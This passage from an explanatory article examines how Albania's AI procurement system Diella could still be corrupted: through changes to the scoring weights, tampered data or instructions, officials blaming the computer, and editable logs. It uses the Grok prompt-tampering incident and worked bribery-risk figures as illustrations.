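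| Hearing appeals | Using threats and violence to make rivals withdraw | None |

Small changes to the criteria can change who wins. Suppose an AI system scores two bids for the city's road contract out of 100 on price and experience. Firm A gets 90 for price and 60 for experience, while Firm B gets 70 and 85. If price counts for 60% of the total, A wins by 78 to 76. If price and experience count equally, B wins by 77.5 to 75. A bidder could therefore win by persuading an official to change the weights, without influencing the system itself.

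An audit might find nothing wrong, since the system would have scored both bids and added up the results correctly. Switching the firms' names wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the advantage comes from the weights. An auditor would have to ask why the official chose those weights, and the official may have a defensible answer, since experience matters in building roads.

### People with power over the system

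An outsider who can't pay an AI system can approach the people who write its instructions or choose its data. Jakes reports concern that Diella's developers could program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption or give it inaccurate information. For example, if someone removed one entry from a register of company owners, a system that relied on the register could miss that two supposed rivals had the same owner.

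Outsiders can also approach anyone with the power to overrule the system. This could be the simplest route under Albania's new plan, because officials still make the final decision. Rama is the most senior of these officials. Kayser-Bril notes in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that a September 2025 decree made him responsible for setting up and running Diella.

The AI system may even make it harder to hold such an official to account. The University of Geneva's Research Center for Corruption Studies argues that procurement requires judgement and that officials might avoid responsibility by saying that "the computer decided". A corrupt official with this excuse faces a lower expected penalty than one who has to defend the choice in person. When Rama announced the appointment, one Albanian predicted on Facebook that the stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame.

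Diella uses technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and Albanian media have linked the project to the Tony Blair Institute, a British organisation that advises governments. A supplier could unintentionally change how Diella ranks bids, just as an update to one of Google's models changed which products the model chose.

A single edit to an AI system's instructions can affect the answers given to a very large number of people. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions that required it to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person or give a motive, so the incident is not evidence that an outsider paid or pressured anyone.

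Users noticed the change to Grok quickly because its answers were so out of place. People would be much less likely to notice if a procurement system gave slightly too much weight to experience.

Control over a system used for many tenders is also worth more than control over any one of them. The 19 AKSHI tenders had an average value of about €3.1 million. If the winner of each kept 10% as profit, an official who decided a single tender would control about €310,000 in profit, while an engineer who could tilt all 19 would control about €5.9 million. The real figures may have been higher, because Tirana Times reports that companies with AKSHI contracts tended to make very high profits relative to their revenue. Kayser-Bril warns that putting Diella in charge of procurement would open the way to corruption "on a new scale", and tilting many tenders at once is one way that could happen.

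### Guarding fewer points of entry

A defender of Diella could reply that a few engineers are easier to guard than hundreds of officials. Software can record every change they make, and a second person can be required to approve it. In response to the Grok incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor its answers around the clock.

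Having fewer people to guard also means fewer chances to catch someone offering bribes. Suppose that a different official decides each of the 19 tenders, and that offering any of them a bribe carries an independent 5% chance of exposure. A group that tries to bribe all 19 has a 62% chance of being exposed at least once. If one engineer can tilt every tender, the group needs to make only one offer. The government would have to raise the chance of exposure for that offer from 5% to 62% to keep the group's risk the same.

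It might well manage this, since it could concentrate all its scrutiny on one place. The comparison also overstates how independent human officials usually are of one another. If the prosecutors are right, two senior officials at AKSHI already had enough power to control all 19 tenders. An AI system whose every change is recorded could be a real improvement on an agency like that.

AKSHI runs Diella, so unless another body holds a copy of the log, the people best placed to alter the system may also be able to alter the log. Even an accurate log can mislead. According to the prosecutors' file, after the kidnapped businessman gave in, a procurement commission member working with the group confirmed in the computer system that the businessman's company had withdrawn. Anyone who checked the entry later would have seen an ordinary withdrawal.

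The evidence against the group came from elsewhere. The Albanian Mechanism traces the case to police investigations of smuggling, drug trafficking and the kidnapping, and says the file includes videos Agasi made of meetings in his office. SPAK could pursue these leads even though they pointed to an agency under the prime minister, and Hoxhaj told Jakes that the government had not interfered. If an independent body like SPAK held a copy of Diella's log that AKSHI couldn't edit, the defender's reply would be much more convincing. The log would also have to cover the budgets and entry requirements that officials set before the system reads any bids.
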